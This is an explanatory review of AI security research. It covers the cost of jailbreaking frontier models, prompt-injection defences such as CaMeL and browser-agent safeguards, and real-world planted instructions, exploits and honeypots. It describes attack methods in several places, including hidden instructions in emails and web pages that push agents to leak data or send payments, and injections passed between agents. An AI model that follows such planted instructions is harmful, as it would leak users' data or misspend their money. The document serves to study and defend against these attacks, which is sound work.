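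The attacks are combinations of 67 building blocks, most of which Timm and colleagues adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set.

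| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |

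The $58 and $278 are simply the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first. Such an attacker tries the combinations one by one, drops those that do badly on eight requests, and tests the rest thoroughly. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

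$$c \times \big[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\big] \times \frac{n}{W} \times r$$

*c* is the average price of one attempt. The bracket is the average number of attempts per combination, where *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test and 103 is the number of attempts needed to be reasonably sure that a jailbreak clears the 75% mark. The fraction is the number of combinations the attacker can expect to go through. Its numerator, *n*, is the size of the pool, and its denominator, *W*, is roughly the number of combinations that would pass both tests. The last factor, *r*, is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all quite different and larger if they resemble each other, because variants of one idea are not separate weaknesses.

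As an invented example, suppose that 10% of combinations pass the short test and one in 20 is universal. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination over 20 combinations, or 350 in all. At 30 cents each, they cost $105 if *r* is 1. Without the short test, the median cost across the five subjects rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
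|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every subject. The models stayed in the same order under all the assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, but the subjects did not. In FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cyber is Grok's weakest subject, at $24 per jailbreak found, whereas in the table above, cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed. The post says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Grok 4.3, the previous version, had ten in biology, all from the expert's combinations.

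Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 minimum cost using a statistical rule of thumb. If *n* random trials produce no success, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% after 1,000 trials. That maximum rate implies a minimum cost, but only for an attacker who picks from the same pool of combinations. A different kind of attack might succeed for much less.

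The automated judges' errors also affect the prices. On 600 answers labelled by people, the judges marked 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the leaderboard probably counts too few jailbreaks. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were correct.

### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts need to jailbreak a system. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other. They had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested.

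The same model can resist jailbreaks better in one subject than in another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of the institute's researchers, said that one jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company has put into its defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack.

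The 2026 figures cover cyber misuse. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI says it expects further testing to find similar ones.

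Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested them for its leaderboard. The results are compatible because the tests were different. Unlike real attackers, the institute's experts could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, and saw at once whether a message had been flagged. OpenAI had also worked to block the reported jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6, and FAR.AI tested the public version.

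Still, the comparison shows that we can learn little about a skilled person from the $14,000. If we assume an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, $14,000 buys 70 hours. An attacker without the institute's access would need longer than its experts did, but nobody has shown that they would need ten times as long. The institute also found more jailbreaks despite OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours, so the amount of computation in a test is a poor measure of the attacker's strength.

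Anthropic has had many outside attackers test its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter its models' inputs and outputs. The title of its 2025 paper on them includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". That total can't be compared with the institute's seven hours, because it adds up the time of everyone who took part, including those who got nowhere. A total of 2,000 hours, for example, could come from 100 people working for 20 hours each.

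Prize money is also hard to interpret. Prizes in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran averaged $500 per challenge, and participants beat every challenge. But organisers set a prize before they know how much work a challenge will take, and people may take part for fun or reputation. If nobody wins a prize, the defence may be strong, or the best attackers may not have tried.

### Costs that are hard to count

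Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They expect such attacks to work better against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard's estimates don't cover attacks of this kind, so they may be far too high for an attacker who can run one.

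These estimates may also be too low, because they assume that the attacker can keep trying. Hundreds of failed requests about nerve agents or explosives are likely to attract attention. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them. Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. An attacker who loses an account has to spend time starting again. The dollar formula doesn't include that time, and neither do the institute's hours, since a company has little reason to ban testers it is working with.

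The attacker's skill also makes a large difference. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini, compared with 77% and 46% of those the expert chose. The $58 doesn't include the expert's pay or the work of building the toolkit, and FAR.AI says its prices show how hard an attack is to find, not what it would sell for. The institute does count people's time, but only specialists' time, and it expects a novice to take far longer.

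Once someone has found a jailbreak, others may be able to use it with little effort or money. The institute's experts, for example, got their 10-minute result using a publicly known weakness. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, it costs them $14 each. Companies can fix weaknesses quickly, though, and Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks partly because they expected exact copies to have stopped working. A jailbreak's value therefore depends on how long it keeps working, which neither the leaderboard nor the institute's times measure.

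### When the answers disagree

The two approaches have more in common than they seem to. An attacker will use the cheapest attack that works, so the real cost of breaking a defence is

$$C^* = \min_{a \in A} C(a)$$

where *A* is the set of all possible attacks and *C*(*a*) is the cost of finding and using attack *a*. A tester can try only some of them. Each success shows that the real cost is no higher than what the tester spent, but a failure shows nothing about attacks that the tester didn't try. Measuring cost well therefore requires the strong, adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ask for. With weak attacks, a tester will overestimate the price of breaking a defence, just as weak attacks once made image defences look robust.

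A defence that anyone can break for $58 does badly under both approaches, and one that survived every attack at any budget would do well under both. The approaches give different results for defences that fail only after a lot of work. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, the system that took 10 minutes to break and the one that took seven hours both failed. Someone who cares how much effort an attack takes would say the second is much better, because many attackers would give up before seven hours.

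Tests that allow different numbers of attempts can rank two defences in opposite order. Suppose attackers succeed against defence A 2% of the time with ten attempts and 100% of the time with 1,000. Against defence B, they succeed 15% of the time with ten attempts and 20% with 1,000. A is better against an attacker who makes only a few attempts, but B is better against a patient one. A single success rate can't show this, so testers should report results for several numbers of attempts.

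The budget a defence should be tested against depends on the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues proposed weighing what an attacker gains from an attack against the resources it requires. On that view, a cost of $14,000 may well deter a spammer but would hardly deter a government or a well-funded terrorist group. For a harm as severe as a biological weapon, a single success may be too many, which is a good reason to assume the attacker has ample resources. A defence that makes each attempt 40 times as expensive could prevent most frequent, smaller harms.

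Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails with one model may also try others. If several models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the cost that matters is that of breaking the cheapest one, which for chemical weapons was about $100 in their careful-attacker estimate. A company that makes its own model harder to break therefore protects the public less than the leaderboard suggests, unless its model can do something the others can't. Biology was the exception in July 2026 because none of the four models had a known universal jailbreak there. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can at least gain time before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

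A test also has to specify whether the attacker faces the model alone or the model with its surrounding safeguards. On a static set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8%, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 97.3%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two strongest models on the leaderboard. The results probably differ because OpenAI's test measures only the model's own refusals. FAR.AI attacked the product that customers use, which includes OpenAI's filters and monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* supports this explanation, because it presents the cyber results from the same comparison, 59% for Sol and 91.5% for Astra, as evidence of better training of the model itself.

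## Whether to secure the model or the system around it

A product can be harder to attack than the model inside it, as was probably true of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some researchers try to train a model until hostile text rarely fools it. Others assume that some text will always fool it, so they limit what a fooled model can do. Limiting the damage especially suits prompt injection, because a hijacked agent usually does harm by acting, and ordinary software can block its actions.

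### Secure systems from insecure parts

This idea is older than language model agents. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* examined machine learning systems with millions of users, with full access to them. Many of the weaknesses it found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. It recommended doing what security engineers do with other software, accepting that some parts are insecure and putting enough barriers around them that an attack isn't worth the effort. For example, it observed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the model. Cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs therefore makes attacks harder without changing the model.

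Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when a company should pay for a robust model at all. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a robust one has accuracy *A* − *z*, and attackers send a share *p* of the inputs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. Both assumptions favour the robust model. The error rates are then

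$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-A) + p}_{\text{ordinary model}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{1-A+z}_{\text{robust model}}$$

and they are equal when *z* = *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* lost at least 4.8 points, which would pay off only if attackers sent about 5% of the inputs. Training a robust model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

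Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build one, and that changes outside the model often deal with the risk more cheaply. But this calculation treats all errors as equally costly. A bank that wrongly lends to an honest customer may get its money back, while a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the same model gives a break-even loss of

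$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

With *k* = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, a robust model would be worth having even if it lost 47 points of accuracy. An agent with access to someone's bank account is probably closer to this case, so its developer can't dismiss attacks as too rare to matter.

### How CaMeL handles an email

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind project (Debenedetti et al., 2025), builds on this design and closes a gap in it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

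1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model, and records that it came from the email.
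4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. In this example, the policy always allows the assistant to fetch an email, but allows it to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the assistant asks the user.

Suppose the email also contains instructions to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never reads them, and its program has no forwarding step, so the inbox isn't forwarded. The instructions might still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no protection against this, but CaMeL's policy check stops the message or refers it to the user.

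This comes close to the parameterised query that Willison wanted in 2022, except that the software around the model, rather than the model itself, keeps commands and data apart. The interpreter's records, called capabilities, can also specify who may receive a piece of data. As *SPA* (2026) points out, developers can express detailed rules this way, but the protection depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. If a developer restricts outgoing email but forgets that calendar invitations also carry text to outsiders, data can still leak through the invitations.

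### The tasks it loses

In June 2026, *SecureClaw* reported that none of the 629 attacks succeeded in a run of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. A zero on a benchmark is weak evidence on its own, as the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues showed. But CaMeL's design gives a reason to expect similar results with other attacks, because an attack's wording cannot influence a planner that never reads it.

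But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks without an attack, and the user's task in 195 of the 629 cases with one. SecureClaw, a rival defence, completed 59 and 356, though it didn't match CaMeL's zero successful attacks. SecureClaw's designers ran the comparison and had an interest in the outcome. They also ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

CaMeL's security also greatly reduced its usefulness in other reruns, including one in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), where it blocked every attack with its policies switched on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 injections succeeded in one category of tests on the model MiMo-v2.5. Separating the two models did little by itself in those tests, so the policies must have provided most of the protection. Two more injections succeeded on a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its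 instructions exactly. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program that would follow any instructions in it, which completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on a wider range of tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and scored 31.0% for usefulness, nearly all of it in the four original AgentDojo settings. It completed none of the shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks from AgentDyn, because its planner couldn't lay them out in advance.

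Planning ahead is even harder for agents that look at a screen and click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner prepare for every screen that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and some small open models did better with it than without it.

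Foerster and colleagues had to leave out the policies because, although a rule about sending email makes sense, a click can log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. An attacker can exploit this by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent then follows a branch that the planner wrote for real notices and ends up on the attacker's site without leaving its plan.

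Agents that give work to other agents cause a different problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, including text that an attacker had planted in the database. It sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

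Their remedy is to pass instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The weakness therefore barely showed up on the benchmark, and exposing it took an attack tailored to the design. The remedy reduced usefulness somewhat, though the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models.

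### Six designs for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe while they depend on current language models. It describes six designs for agents that do less but resist attack. The designs follow, to different degrees, the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

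| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can do only what its developer anticipated |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | The data can still change what goes into an action, such as the text of an email |
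| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads outside text | An attacker can tamper with the quarantined model's answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | The data can still change what goes into an action |
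| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | It protects only against injections in the user's prompt |

The right design depends on the task. A shop's chatbot that finds orders and points customers to the settings page can work as an action selector. For an assistant that sorts files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer using a separate, isolated model for each file. With a fixed plan, an assistant that may only search for files and move them could still move private ones to a public drive.

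They expected an email and calendar assistant to lose little from planning in advance, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. The loss appears much larger in CaMeL's reruns on AgentDojo. Part of the gap arises because some AgentDojo tasks tell the agent to act on a document's contents. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from the design and how much from the software or the planning model.

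Asking the user to approve each important action is simpler and works with any design, but it depends on the user paying attention. Willison worries that tired users will approve everything, as do Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Even an alert user could miss private data that an attacker has made the assistant hide in a reply.

### Where only the model can help

Agents can't complete some tasks under CaMeL, which is one reason to also train the model. People want agents for work they can't specify in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a landlord's email requires, the email becomes part of the instructions. A policy can limit payments to known accounts, but the agent still has to judge which of the landlord's requests are reasonable.

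*The LLMbda Calculus* gives some evidence that this limit is general. Two injections had succeeded in CaMeL's own AgentDojo tests. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. The other was a quirk of scoring, since quoting hotel reviews word for word counted as a successful attack. Three other systems that track data flow had trouble with the same kinds of case.

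Rules about actions also don't detect false content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. Only a model that resists the injection, or a person who reads the email before it is sent, will keep the false schedule from reaching the boss.

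The methods of computer security carry over less well to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for the system approach and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data. But it applies its argument only to the point at which an agent acts. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the explanation itself is the harm, and there is no later payment or email to block. A developer can still filter the answers or close the accounts of people who keep trying. But the filter has to recognise harmful text, and Rando and colleagues say nobody has defined what counts as harmful.

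Training has also produced results. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained GPT-5.6 on its injections. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. This is the easiest kind of resistance to achieve, because GPT-Red supplied the training examples, and, as with image models, it may not extend to other attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* noted that the improvement was in direct injection and that, given the results for indirect injection, an agent's security still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

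### Browsing agents at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

A browsing agent is hard to secure with either approach, because anyone can publish a web page and the agent has to react to what it finds. In 2025 and 2026, all three companies described combining trained models with outside checks, in different proportions.

Google's version borrows most from CaMeL. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that does read web pages, so an injection can mislead it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. This design keeps the flexibility that CaMeL gives up, but it relies on a model's judgement where CaMeL uses a fixed program.

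Chrome also limits which websites the agent may read and which ones it may click or type on. Parker says the first version tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act. Ordinary code checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one. The agent is also supposed to stop before making a purchase or sending a message. Google trains Gemini on known attacks, runs a detector on every page, and offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who breach the boundaries. Its engineers use attack success rates to judge each change to the defences, but Parker doesn't report those rates.

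OpenAI relied heavily on training to secure Atlas, its browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses before criminals find them. According to The Decoder, the company keeps training new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, and calls guarantees like those from fixed rules "challenging". Atlas also had limits outside the model. Fortune (2025) mentions a mode in which the agent works without the user's passwords, and another in which the user must confirm payments and messages.

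Three months later, OpenAI put more weight on limiting the damage from successful attacks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks now resemble this kind of deception more than crude commands, and filters on incoming text usually miss them. In most of the cases OpenAI knows about, the agent refuses because of its safety training. If the agent is fooled, a check called Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to approve sending it or blocks it. Because Safe Url focuses on outgoing data, it would do little about a false hotel recommendation. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust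 to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic published the most useful numbers for comparing the two approaches. In November 2025 it tested four models in its Chrome extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per test environment. The table gives the attack success rates it reported.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With the new safeguards |
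|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards removed at least 80% of the successful attacks on every model, while the original ones removed at most 22%. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards removed about 42%. In this test, better safeguards helped more than a better model, and the two together helped most. But the safeguards are mainly classifiers that scan incoming text for injections, and adaptive attackers have beaten such filters before. The safeguards also don't limit what a fooled agent can do, so the figures provide little evidence about designs like CaMeL.

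The rates also appear to count individual attempts. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. Successes probably cluster in a few environments, which would make the real figure lower. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

Results for a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, were better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though by the rule of thumb that FAR.AI used, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. At rates this low, outside controls become a backup for rare failures, and a developer can use stricter ones if they seldom interrupt the user.

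### Deciding where to put the defences

A company that wants both kinds of protection still has to decide how much to spend on each. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) proposes a method for deciding and applies it to a medical assistant that can read patients' records. The paper starts with three goals an attacker might have: interfering with treatment, stealing records, or making the service unavailable. For each goal, it draws a tree of the ways to reach it and attaches possible defences to the steps.

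To steal records by prompt injection, for example, an attacker must first control text that reaches the model, either by posing as a patient or by intercepting someone's connection. Stronger logins and encrypted connections make that first step harder, guardrails on the prompt make the injection harder, and restricting which records the assistant can open reduces the damage.

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate how easy each step is with CVSS, the scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws. The score depends on how the attacker gets access, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. They combine the scores along each path, then recalculate them for different sets of defences at different costs. Earlier work found that CVSS scores for single attacks on language models were too similar to be of much use. Scoring whole paths avoids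 some of this problem, because two similar injections may need very different preparation.

They found that ordinary hacking, attacks on the model and prompt injection often pass through the same few points in the system, so a defence there can hinder several attacks. But the scores are partly estimates, because many attacks on language models have no recorded flaw to take a score from. Somebody also has to estimate how much harder a guardrail makes an injection, and the designers of most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had badly overestimated this.

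## What attackers have been seen to do

We can't tell from an attack's estimated cost whether anyone is attempting it. To find out, people have looked for flaws in products, collected cases of malicious use, searched the web for planted instructions and set up decoys for attackers to find. Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. Jailbreaks are recorded mainly in the private logs of companies that run chatbots, where outsiders can't count them.

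Attacks on language model applications should also be distinguished from attacks that use AI to break into ordinary computers. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes decoys that researchers have built since late 2024 to catch AI agents sent by attackers. In some, the defender plants a prompt injection that makes the attacking agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work. A rise in break-ins by such agents would show that criminals find AI useful, but not that they are attacking other people's AI assistants.

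### EchoLeak

The best-known prompt injection flaw in a real product is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that a single email from an outsider could cause Copilot to leak data without the user clicking on anything. The attack had to get past several protections, including Microsoft's prompt injection detector.

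The security firm Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that he had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

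Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak against a victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that Microsoft said no one had exploited it in the wild. In the public vulnerability record kept by GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates technical impact "total" and exploitation "none". But CISA made that entry three days after the flaw became public, and outsiders can't check Microsoft's logs.

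EchoLeak shows that a plausible attacker could have harmed users of a real system, which is what Gilmer and colleagues wanted from a threat model. Researchers have kept finding such flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, the browser extension whose safeguards Anthropic had measured the previous November. But the flaws researchers find mostly reflect where they have looked.

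### Scams aimed at AI systems

Some planted instructions come from people clearly trying to make money. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 versions of hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 had reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known case of its kind. However, it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in actual use.

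The report also presents twelve other cases. In one, attackers try to get AI systems to recommend a phishing site that poses as a betting company. In others, they try to make an agent send $5,000 to a stranger, make a donation or buy running shoes. Some cases look more like jokes or protests, such as a page with instructions to output the same word five million times.

Among the attacks Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't report how many detections these percentages are based on or what period they cover. It also rates severity by what would happen if the attack worked, so an instruction to delete an AI's database counts as critical even if no AI would obey it. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks,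 which gives it some reason to present them as serious.

Two reports from July 2026 suggest that criminals were becoming more interested in prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites that the security company Zscaler found, which contained hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers on closed criminal forums were offering prompt injection tools by subscription, starting at about $150 a month. The sellers evidently expect customers, but they can make money whether or not the tools work.

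### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari et al. (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted planted instructions more systematically by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion pages and files for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and the like. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

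| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making its output useless | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
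| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because an instruction can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must contain both. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.8%. Most of the people behind the instructions therefore probably run websites and want AI companies' crawlers to leave their content alone, rather than to rob people who use assistants.

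This conflict is real, but few research papers model it. In AgentDojo, the attacker tries to get money or private data from the user, but only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were meant to steal data. Attempts to influence hiring, a standard example in the literature, are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting a job candidate.

In one test, 13 models summarised web pages containing planted instructions, over 5,200 trials. Some smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the text kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. In AgentDojo's 2024 tests, a generic message succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time. The two tests differ in many ways, but the instructions people plant on real pages seem much weaker than the ones researchers write. A summarising test also can't show what an agent with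 access to someone's email would do.

The search method probably makes attackers look cruder than they are. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 stock phrases, many of them commands to forget earlier instructions, and 99% of the instructions they found were meant to replace the model's task. An attack that relies on ordinary deception, as OpenAI says the most effective ones do, might contain none of these phrases.

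Google published a similar search in April 2026, using several editions of the same archive. It filtered pages by phrase, had its Gemini model classify the results, and had people check them. Most of the instructions were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Some were helpful, such as a request that AI summaries include relevant context for readers. A few were designed to steal data, but the example Google shows was a website author's experiment. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase may have started from a very small number.

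The security company Forcepoint found planted instructions too. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought identical wording on several sites suggested organised tools. That inference is weak, because harmless instructions are also copied across sites. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95% of their cases. One template, meant only to make a model repeat something endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts.

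### Decoys on the internet

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, set up to record what visitors try. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis ran four decoys that imitated servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open models. Ollama requires no password by default, and many people accidentally leave their servers open to the internet. The decoys ran in a commercial cloud and a university network for 84 days, ending on September 20, 2026, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

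About 79% of these requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. Another 56,063 were prompts to a model, and over half of those were simple sums, probably sent to check that the model worked. Only 19 prompts requested harmful content, such as instructions for making illegal drugs.

Other visitors used ordinary hacking methods. They tried to read password files, steal cloud credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The decoys also received 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so they no longer refuse. A person with such a model doesn't need a jailbreak, although the model may be less capable than the best commercial ones.

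Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports similar behaviour on a wider variety of decoys but gives no counts. Attackers exploited some software flaws within a day of their publication and tried to run their own models and agents on other people's servers. In one case, they pointed an automated hacking agent at a live website. That attack belongs to both categories, since they hijacked an AI server to use AI against another target.

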